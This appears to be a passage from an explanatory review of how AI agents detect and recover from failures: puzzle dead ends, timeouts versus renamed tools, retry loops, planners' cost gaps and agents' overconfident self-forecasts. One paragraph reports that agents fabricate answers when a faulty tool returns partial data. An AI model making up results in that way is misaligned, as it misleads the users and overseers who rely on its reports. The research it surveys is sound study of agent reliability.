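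| Information | Treated the failure as a missed click | Restarted promptly | Recovered within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| The board is lost | 3 | 22 | 23 |
| The board is lost, and the button's name | 5 | 22 | 22 |

Without the message, the agent typically wrote that the screw hadn't moved and tried another hole. In seven of the eight runs where it recovered unaided, it had correctly stated before restarting that the holes were full. Naming the button made no difference, so the agent's difficulty was recognising the situation, not finding the control. It never restarted on any of 12 boards that were still solvable.

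Besides stating a fact, the message told the agent that it had to recover before it could make progress, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction.

Zhang and colleagues tested each of the three models on six dead ends, with and without a message saying that the position was lost. Without the message, Terra recovered in five runs, Sol in two and Luna in none. With it, Terra recovered in all six, and Sol and Luna in five each. But the message was not always enough. In another game, Nut and Bolt, no model recovered in any of 27 runs, even with the message and the button's name.

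### When a missed click is the better guess

Zhang and colleagues point out that blaming the click is a reasonable default in graphical interfaces, where a rejected action often does mean that the agent missed its target. A simple calculation shows how long this default should last. Suppose one move in ten fails on a playable board, independently of the others, and every move fails on a lost one. If the agent starts with a 2 percent probability that the board is lost, Bayes' rule gives

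$$P(\text{lost after } n \text{ rejections})=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\cdot 0.1^{\,n}}$$

The probability that the board is lost is 17 percent after one rejection, 67 percent after two and 95 percent after three. The agent should therefore attribute the first rejection to a missed click, but conclude after the second that the board is probably lost. If lost boards are common, as they are in Bolt Unscrew, it should reach that conclusion sooner. With a starting probability of 20 percent, a single rejection raises the probability to 71 percent.

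The calculation assumes misses are independent. An agent that has misjudged the position of a hole will miss it every time, so repeated rejections at that hole give little information about the board. Trying other holes is a sensible way to test for such a misjudgment, but if those moves fail too, the agent has to count those failures as evidence that the board is lost.

### New attempts with the old plan

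Recovering from a dead end usually did not lead to a better attempt. After receiving the message, GPT-5.6-Sol returned to a playable board in 45 runs, but in 34 of them it created another dead end, typically about two minutes later.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether remembering the failure would help. They restarted levels that an agent had lost and gave it either no memory of the failed attempt, the full history, or a summary that the agent had written. None of the 126 retries completed the level, and 79 percent ended in the same dead end as before. The type of memory often changed the agent's first move but seldom where it ended up.

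The written summaries suggest why. All 24 attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that had not registered. None identified the lack of free holes as the cause or proposed a different plan, and 15 recommended continuing with the failed one. An agent that reads such a summary has no reason to play differently. Some recorded histories stopped before the final lost board, which gave the agent less evidence, but earlier images in several of these already showed the holes filled.

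The lack of any successes is weaker evidence than it looks, because each retry had only five minutes. In the earlier test, no run exceeded 24 actions in that time, and the known solution to the first level takes 16 moves, which leaves little room for mistakes. The repeated dead ends are more informative, because an agent that had learned what caused them could have avoided them even if it ran out of time.

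Knowing the rules helped only a little. With a card explaining each game, GPT-5.6-Sol could correctly state 88 percent of the rules at the end of a session, up from 43 percent without it, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50 to 60 percent. An agent can know that every screw needs a free hole and still fail to foresee that its next move will fill the last one.

### What stronger models do differently

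Zhang and colleagues did not run the controlled dead-end tests on GPT-6-Astra, but its ordinary play includes a similar case. On a hard Bolt Unscrew level, the human player and Astra both began by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The human then changed the opening, removed 12 boards on the second attempt and completed the level on the third. When Astra could also write and run code, it lost its first five attempts without removing a board and completed the level on its eighth. Without code, it reached this level only two minutes before the time limit. These single games show that a strong model can repeat a dead end, but not how often it does.

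In Maze Paint, where a ball paints the cells it slides across, the strongest models seldom returned to an earlier state. Astra returned to an earlier position with the same cells painted in 1.0 percent of observations, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna. This fits the idea that stronger models keep better track of what is visible. In Bolt Unscrew, models also have to judge which later moves each move will rule out.

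The benchmark's instructions may have encouraged persistence. They allowed agents to undo moves and restart, and told them not to treat repeated failure or elapsed time as a reason to stop. Even so, the three weakest OpenAI models gave up on 56 to 69 percent of objectives when playing without code.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), in which agents follow links from one Wikipedia page to another, also found that recovery varies by model and difficulty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13 percent of easy tasks and recovered in 62 percent of those cases. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73 percent of the time, but Kimi recovered in 29 percent of those cases and Llama in 17 percent, so the loop rate alone doesn't show how often a model stays stuck. On hard tasks, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page an average of 7.1 times.

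### When retrying is right

Some agents have the opposite problem and give up on actions that would have worked. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 28 software tools random names, so agents had to find out by trial what each one did. Each episode had five tasks in a row, and each model attempted 20 episodes in each condition.

In one condition, 15 percent of valid calls returned a timeout message at random. These failures were independent, so repeating the call was the right response, and it worked 85 percent of the time. Timeouts didn't count towards the limit of 100 actions per task, so an agent lost almost nothing by retrying.

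The table shows how often five of the models repeated a call immediately after a timeout, and how many episodes they completed. "All conditions" adds changing tool names and short time windows as further difficulties. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Immediate retries, timeouts only | Immediate retries, all conditions | Completed, timeouts only | Completed, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
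| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8 | 83.5 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 34.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9 | 44.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9 | 19.0 | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

Toh and colleagues interpret a high retry rate as a sign that a model recognises a temporary fault. But Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely retried immediately and still completed 85 percent of episodes, so an immediate retry isn't always necessary. GPT-5.4 retried far more often and completed only 5 percent, mainly because it struggled with the random names even without timeouts.

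### Timeouts and changed tools

Between tasks, Toh and colleagues reassigned seven of the 28 tool names to different tools, which created failures that retrying could not fix. In one episode, Qwen 3.6 27B kept calling a name that had previously searched files and now returned empty results. It reasoned that the file it wanted might have a number at the end of its name and tried new search patterns, but didn't consider that the tool had changed.

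Across all 15 models, the average completion rate was 93 percent when the tools had their normal names and 3 percent with all the conditions combined. Hiding the names caused most of this drop, alone reducing completion to 32 percent. From there, adding timeouts lowered it to 26 percent, changing the names between tasks lowered it to 23 percent, and time windows, which required an agent to finish certain steps within ten actions, lowered it to 19 percent.

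Combining the three problems hurt the strongest models much more than their separate effects suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with timeouts alone and with changing names alone, and 70 percent with time windows, but none with all three. Part of the reason may be that a timeout is hard to tell from a changed tool. Toh and colleagues did not test timeouts and changing names together without time windows, so the results don't show how much this difficulty contributed.

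Under all conditions, the share of timed-out calls that an agent eventually repeated fell for eight models and rose for seven. Sonnet 5 retried more often, and its calls to outdated names rose from 2.33 to 5.32 per task.

The agents could have told the two kinds of failure apart, because a timeout produced a timeout message, whereas a renamed tool produced another tool's output or an error about its arguments. That output could also have helped them find the missing tool, because the seven names had shifted round in a ring. For example, if the old name for searching files now runs a network test, the agent can call the network test's old name, see which tool runs, and continue until it finds the file search. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent has a complete record of the old names. But Gemini 3.1 Pro took the next step in this chain in only 11.0 percent of opportunities, compared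 with 10.8 percent for random choice. Sonnet 5 did so in 14.1 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for random choice.

Memory helped more here than in the puzzles. Toh and colleagues gave four models a permanent record of what each tool did and how the agent had solved earlier tasks. Under all conditions, this raised their completion rate by 9 percentage points on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 20 to 50 percent. This is probably because the record described the tools, while the puzzle summaries mostly described clicks that seemed to have missed. But a record can go out of date. When names changed, memory reduced Qwen's outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

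Together, the two benchmarks suggest that agents struggle to tell temporary failures from lasting ones. Making agents more persistent would help some of them with timeouts but keep others on lost boards for longer, and making them less persistent would do the reverse.

Explaining a fault to an agent can help when more attempts alone do not. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) compared the effects of ten additional rounds of interaction and a brief explanation of the fault on 200 tasks with faulty tools. The explanation alone turned most failures into successes, which supports the paper's conclusion that the failures mainly came from poor diagnosis. But an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still not act on it. In an example from *When Tools Fail* (2026), a model recognised that a tool's data was permanently corrupted but went on to the next step, which it should have skipped.

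An error message can also appear after an action that worked, as when a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that retried automatically often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the outside system's state before each retry reduced these repetitions, but the check could return outdated information.

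An agent that misreads a failure may also make up an answer instead of retrying. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents made up answers in up to 38 percent of cases when a faulty tool returned partial data. When the tool refused access, they tended to report the failure.

### Repetition copied from the transcript

A simpler explanation for retry loops is that language models tend to repeat text they have just read. A failed call stays in the transcript, so the model may copy it whatever the error message says. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Let π(a | C) be the probability that a model writes call a after transcript C, and let o be the error message that follows the call. Gumaan measures

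$$G=\log\pi(a\mid C)-\log\pi(a\mid C,a,o)$$

G is positive if the error message works as intended and makes the failed call less likely. G was negative on average for all six models. Averaged over the models, the probability of choosing the failed call from a fixed set of four rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the transcript. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83 percent of the increase remained. Shortening the message or adding a hint about how to correct the call had no measurable effect. Quoting the failed call in the message made repetition slightly more likely, and a second failure of the same call made it much more likely.

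Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with different ways of handling failed calls. The table shows the percentage of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call, and the percentage of tasks solved.

| Treatment of failed calls | Repeats (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31 | 42 |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 58 |
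| Delete the call and the message | 80 | 33 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16 | 33 |
| Keep both, but block the failed text | 8 | 42 |

Deleting the failure from the transcript made repetition far more common. The model always chose its most likely next word, so the same transcript produced the same call. A deterministic planner that replans from an unchanged state loops in the same way. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition. It raised the number of tasks solved, but Gumaan could not identify why. Blocking the failed text nearly eliminated repetition, but the model didn't solve any more tasks.

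Seeing the record of its latest call and the result made a larger model much less likely to repeat the call, which seems at first to contradict the copying explanation. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared 300 transcripts from Qwen3-8B with copies that lacked this record. The model repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it.

The difference may come partly from how the researchers chose the calls. In the probability tests, Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models had been unlikely to write them. Seeing such a call could only make a model more likely to write it. Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had chosen itself and might well choose again if the record of them was deleted. In Gumaan's free-running test, where the model also made its own mistakes, deleting the record increased repetition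 too. Both studies therefore indicate that an agent needs some record of what it has tried. Copying may add to the problem in small models, but Gumaan warns against extending the trend to much larger ones.

Having a record of earlier calls doesn't always stop an agent from repeating them. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result as before. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of tasks with its full history and in 57.3 percent when software replaced older parts of the history with summaries. In about a quarter of tasks with summaries, it repeated a call whose exact text was still in the transcript.

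Copying also can't explain most of the repeated dead ends in the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on six failures each. When the failed attempt was cleared from memory and the models had only the board, 12 of 18 retries still reached the same dead end, compared with 16 of 18 with the full history and 15 of 18 with a summary. Copying could account for part of this small difference.

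Varying an agent's actions can break a loop without improving the agent's diagnosis of the failure. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that moderate noise in an agent's observations was associated with fewer action loops, and that conditions with fewer loops had higher success rates. This resembles the four-legged robot that freed itself from walls by choosing random targets.

Chen and colleagues instead trained models to avoid loops. They paired each repeated call with the first later action that broke the loop, then trained the model to prefer the later action. With summarised histories, this cut the share of Qwen3-8B tasks containing a loop from 57.3 to 6.1 percent and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7. The success rate hardly changed, going from 25.1 to 25.9 percent, but on the larger Qwen3-32B it rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

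### Software without a limit

The fault can also lie in the software around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of the projects (0.7 percent), and 17 of the faults were retries with no limit. One program asks a language model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the answer, so it never stops if the model keeps returning badly formatted plans.

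Some projects put the limit in the wrong place. For example, an agent may get only ten steps per attempt, while the surrounding program starts a new attempt after every failure. Popular software kits for building agents include step limits, but developers can omit them, disable them or apply them to only part of a loop.

These faults explain why some loops never end, but not why an agent keeps choosing a failing action. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where an agent makes no progress for reasons that can't be seen in the code. The agents in the puzzle experiments had strict time limits and still returned to the same dead ends.

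A retry limit also works differently for the two kinds of failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an add-on for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error. If calls time out at random 15 percent of the time, the first call and all three retries would fail in about one of 2,000 cases. On a lost Bolt Unscrew board, the same rule would add three more rejected moves, and the agent would still have to realize that it needs to restart.

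## Measuring the difference between estimated and true plan quality

The gap of a plan is its true cost minus its estimated cost:

$$\text{gap}=V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V(s)$$

Here π is the policy the planner chose, V^π(s) is its average cost in the world, and V̂(s) is the cost the planner predicts. A positive gap means that the plan is worse than predicted. At the stiff door, which opens on one push in ten, a robot using all-outcomes determinization predicts a cost of 1 but incurs an average cost of 10, so the gap is 9. At a bolted door, the gap is infinite.

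The gap differs from the loss caused by a bad choice. The detour costs 8, so the robot at the stiff door loses only 2 by pushing instead. If there were no detour, the gap would still be 9, but the robot would lose nothing by pushing.

### When the sign is predictable

All-outcomes determinization, hindsight optimization and QMDP can overestimate a plan's quality but not underestimate it, because each gives the planner an ability the agent lacks. This assumes that the full model is correct and that the planner finds the best plan in the simplified model.

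All-outcomes determinization lets the planner choose how each action turns out. If an agent follows a policy in the world and reaches the goal, the sequence of events is also a plan in the determinized model, with the same cost. The minimum plan cost in that model is therefore no higher than the cost of any such run, and so no higher than their average cost.

Similar reasoning applies to the other two methods. A planner that knows the future, or will soon see the hidden state, could ignore that knowledge and do what the real agent does. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as the agent's. With only a few sampled futures, this holds on average but not for every sample.

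| Method | Example | Power the agent lacks | Estimated cost | True cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-outcomes determinization | Stiff door | Choosing the outcome of each push | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Hindsight optimization | Stiff door | Knowing how later pushes will turn out | 6.13 | 10 | 3.87 |
| QMDP | Door with an even chance of a bolt | Knowing after one push whether there is a bolt | 5.75 | 7.61 | 1.86 |

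In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a limited version of this power. Their algorithm estimates each probability from samples, with a margin of error, and plans with the most favourable values within that margin. As long as the true probabilities lie within the margin, the estimated cost never exceeds the lowest true cost.

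An estimate that never overestimates an action's cost is useful for ruling actions out. If the estimate is higher than the known cost of an alternative, the agent can safely reject the action. A low estimate doesn't show that the action is good.

A model with a single outcome per action can underestimate or overestimate a plan's cost. If each push opens a door 60 percent of the time, most-likely-outcome determinization predicts a cost of 1 for opening it, but the true expected cost is 1.67. Suppose the detour usually costs 8, but three times in ten someone meets the robot on the way and lets it in, for a total cost of 4. The model still predicts 8, but the average is 6.8, so the true cost minus the predicted cost is −1.2.

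The sign is also unpredictable if the full model is wrong, since it may leave out either a bolt or a second entrance.

### Choosing the action that looks best

When a planner picks the action with the highest estimated success rate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimates as a whole are unbiased. Suppose ten actions each succeed 30 percent of the time, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen action appears, on average, to succeed about 45 percent of the time. With 100 actions, the figure would be about 55 percent.

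Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen one fell short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that it shrinks more slowly than they had first calculated. With true values 1 apart, the best option was chosen 73 percent of the time, but the average shortfall was 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported.

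If the planner doesn't update its estimates after a failure, the same error remains and it chooses the same action again. This does no harm among ten equally good actions, because the other nine are no better. It does harm if there is a reliable alternative. If the planner estimates an action's success rate at 45 percent but the true rate is 30 percent, the estimated average is 2.2 attempts per success and the true average is 3.3. If the reliable alternative takes as much effort as three attempts, the planner keeps choosing the worse option.

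Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the average for similar options. For example, if true success rates average 0.30, and both the rates and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, an estimate of 0.45 becomes 0.375. The planner still has to learn from failures, because a hidden cause may have reduced this action's chance of success to zero.

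### How small errors add up

The gap builds up one step at a time. After each action, compare the cost so far with the planner's revised estimate of what remains:

$$\delta=c+\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)$$

Here c is the cost of the action, and V̂(s) and V̂(s′) are the estimated remaining costs before and after it. If the run reaches the goal, adding up all the δs cancels every estimate except the first, leaving the total cost minus the original prediction. The average of this difference over runs is the gap between estimated and true plan quality.

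With the original door model, the estimate outside the door is 2. A failed push gives δ = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and a successful one gives δ = 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. If the door opens half the time, these average to zero. If the door is bolted, every push fails and adds 1, so the total grows without limit.

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the total error when later rewards are discounted. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the model gets them right. Let ε be the largest total difference, added over all possible next states, between the model's probabilities and the true ones. With discount factor γ, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form of the lemma as

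$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At each step, the model assigns at most ε/2 of the probability to the wrong states. Being in a wrong state can change the value by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest total discounted reward possible in an endless run. Adding up these errors over all later steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, so ε is 0.02. The lemma then limits the error only to 99, when the highest possible value is 100. This limit is loose because it can count the same probability as misplaced many times. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter limit, which is 49.75 here, and show that no smaller limit is possible.

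Their worst case closely resembles the bolted door. In one world, the agent stays in the same state forever and earns 1 at each step. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of leaving that state, after which it earns nothing. The two worlds are almost identical over one step but very different over a long run.

Without discounting, the run has no fixed length, and Tarbouriech and colleagues warn that errors "may accumulate indefinitely". Their version of the lemma therefore applies only under a condition. Let c_min be the lowest cost of any action and V̂_max the highest predicted cost of the policy from any state. If ε·V̂_max is at most c_min/2, the true cost is at most

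$$\Big(1+\frac{2\varepsilon\hat V_{\max}}{c_{\min}}\Big)\hat V$$

Suppose a model gives the stiff door a 0.11 chance of opening when the true chance is 0.10. Then ε = 0.02 and the predicted cost is 9.09, so the condition holds. The result guarantees that the true cost is at most 12.4, and it is in fact 10.

Suppose the door is bolted, but the model assigns each push a probability p of opening it. Then ε = 2p and the predicted cost is c/p, where c is the cost of a push, so their product is 2c for any p. Reducing p makes the model more accurate at each step but increases the predicted number of pushes by the same factor, so the condition never holds. The paper prints the limit in the condition as 2c_min, which this door would just satisfy, but the proof requires c_min/2.

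### How discounting hides a loop

Discounting makes the cost of endless failure finite. If each failed push costs c, the total is c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.95, pushing a bolted door forever costs 20, the same as waiting forever at the two doors. Discounting also lowers the original model's prediction from 2 to 1.90, so the gap appears to be 18.1, although the undiscounted gap is infinite. If only one door in 100 is bolted and the rest open half the time, the average gap is 0.18, which an evaluator could easily dismiss as noise.

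Discounting can also change which action looks better. If the detour carried an immediate penalty of 25, an agent with this discount factor would prefer to push forever, even if it knew about the bolt.

A discount factor of 0.95 has the same effect as a 5 percent chance that the run ends after each step. It is appropriate if something, such as a flat battery, really will end the run. Otherwise it leaves out most of the steps a loop wastes. A step limit in a benchmark has a similar effect, since a robot that would never get inside gets the same score as one that needed one more step.

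### Model error and search error

An agent may fail because its model is wrong or because the planner misses a good plan that would have scored well under the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* measures how much of the failure a different planner could avoid using only the model, its cost formula and a fixed amount of computation. *Model error* is the lowest failure rate that any such planner could achieve, and *search error* is the current planner's failure rate minus the model error.

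Nobody can test every possible planner, but testing one better planner gives a lower bound on search error. If it uses the same model and avoids a share of the failures, search error caused at least that share.

The researchers tested three published world models on a block-pushing task and two navigation tasks. The models take movements in groups of five. The usual planner, CEM, samples each of the five at random, so they partly cancel out and produce too little overall movement. The new planner samples one movement per group and repeats it five times. With the same number of sampled plans, it reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55 percent of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

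The share was at least 74 percent on the navigation tasks, where failures fell from 70 to 18, and 34 percent on block pushing, where they fell from 65 to 43. The model didn't necessarily cause the remaining failures, because an even better planner might avoid some of them.

The researchers also tried repeated movements with a planner that executes the single plan the model rates best. CEM instead executes an average of several good plans. With one of the world models, repeating movements raised this single-plan planner's success on both navigation tasks but lowered it on block pushing, from 52 to 34 of 96 episodes. On 24 of the block-pushing tasks, CEM with repeated movements succeeded 21 times, with a median predicted final cost of 0.075 and a median actual cost of 0.081. The single-plan planner succeeded 6 times, with a median predicted cost of 0.132 and a median actual cost of 0.535. More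 than a third of its five-step movements went beyond the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 percent for CEM. This looks like the optimizer's curse, since searching for the lowest predicted cost can lead to plans where the model's predictions are most wrong.

The paper counts such failures as search error because another planner avoids them with the same model. By this definition, even the loop at the bolted door can count as a search error, because a planner that sometimes chose at random would eventually take the detour. The split therefore shows whether changing the planner would help, but not whether the model's predictions were right.

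### Why tests of single predictions miss loops

A model can do well on recorded data and badly in use because the agent's actions determine which predictions matter. Suppose 1 percent of doors are bolted and the rest open at the first push. In a test with one push at each of 1,000 doors, a model that always predicts success is right 99 percent of the time. If a robot uses the model with a limit of 100 pushes per door, it pushes 990 times at the unbolted doors and 1,000 times at the ten bolted ones, so about half of the predictions it acts on are wrong.

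Scoring one plan per door would miss this too, because 99 percent of the plans would succeed. The loop appears only when the robot acts, observes the result and plans again. During the stalls described earlier, for instance, the world model kept predicting progress that the robot did not make.

Frequent replanning can also make up for poor plans. In 600 navigation episodes from *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, the usual planner had failed in 179 after its first plan but in only 33 after three rounds of planning. On block pushing with one of the models, three rounds reduced the failures only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. A test of single plans would therefore have greatly overstated the failures in navigation but only slightly overstated those in block pushing.

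Predicting several steps ahead raises a related problem, because the model uses its own earlier predictions as input. In an example from Talvitie (2018), *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, a flawed model of a simple shooting game predicts an image that the real game never shows. A reward function that is perfect on real images may assign any value to this one. Talvitie proves that, under certain conditions, checking the model on states it has generated gives a tighter bound on planning error than checking it only on real states.

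### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Researchers can ask a language-model agent how likely it is to succeed and compare the answer with its actual success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, against a true success rate of 35 percent. It was 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22 percent, and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27 percent. Asking the second agent to look for bugs before estimating reduced the overestimates to between 20 and 40 percentage points.

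Overestimates also appear before and during the work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for a forecast before they started command-line tasks, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded agents' confidence during long tasks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks and asked them afterwards to predict their scores on hidden test cases.

| Study | Time of forecast | Average overestimate (percentage points) |
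|---|---|---|
| *Blind Spots* | Before starting | 13 to 41, depending on the model and benchmark |
| *Last Step Matters* | Halfway | 46 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | After finishing | 34 to 55, depending on the model |
| Cole and colleagues | After finishing | 21 |

The choice of tasks may explain part of this gap. Cole and colleagues, for example, rejected tasks that leading agents already did well on. An agent whose forecasts were accurate for ordinary work would look overconfident on tasks selected this way.

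Agents can remain overconfident after seeing their own failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Every model saw the results of its earlier contracts, yet its average forecast of success stayed above 50 percent. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts, so the mistakes came mainly from the forecasts.

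A false impression of progress can raise confidence further. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models to judge their progress as they acted in physical or simulated environments. When a model wrongly reported progress and kept the same forecast of the final outcome, its confidence in that forecast rose on average, though less than after real progress. An agent in a retry loop could therefore grow more confident while making no progress.

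Agents can underestimate some of a task's demands and overestimate others, such as time. In *AgentTime* (2026), three models predicted how long they would take on 222 tasks, and 63 to 83 percent of each model's forecasts were too high.

### When a poor estimate does no harm

When a planner makes a single choice among fixed options, inaccurate estimates don't matter as long as they rank the options correctly. For example, a planner that underestimates every option by the same amount still picks the best one.

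Cole and colleagues found that scores on the test cases visible to the agent were 18 points too high on average but still helped to identify the better attempts. For each model and task, they took the attempt with the highest visible score. On average, its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than that of a random attempt, about half of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

The ranking tended to be less useful on tasks with a larger gap. Across 21 tasks, the correlation between the size of the gap and the share of the possible improvement achieved was −0.81. In one task, detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every attempt received a perfect visible score, so the scores couldn't be used to rank the attempts.

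An agent that can stop also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of success, not just a ranking of attempts, because it has to weigh that chance against the resources an attempt would use. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, some models earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they declined more contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

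A ranking that is correct at first can also become wrong after a failure. When the door has an even chance of being bolted, pushing is better than the detour only for the first two pushes, but the averaging model always ranks pushing first.

Predicting which tasks are hard is also different from predicting whether the current attempt will work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it for matching the eventual result. On simulated household tasks, the average difference between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. The model's confidence also indicated earlier which tasks it was likely to fail, but became no better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In a second set of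 text-based games, it did become better at distinguishing them during the first few steps.

Lower confidence would help such an agent decline hopeless tasks. To decide whether to repeat an action that has just failed, it also needs to judge how likely the next attempt is to work.
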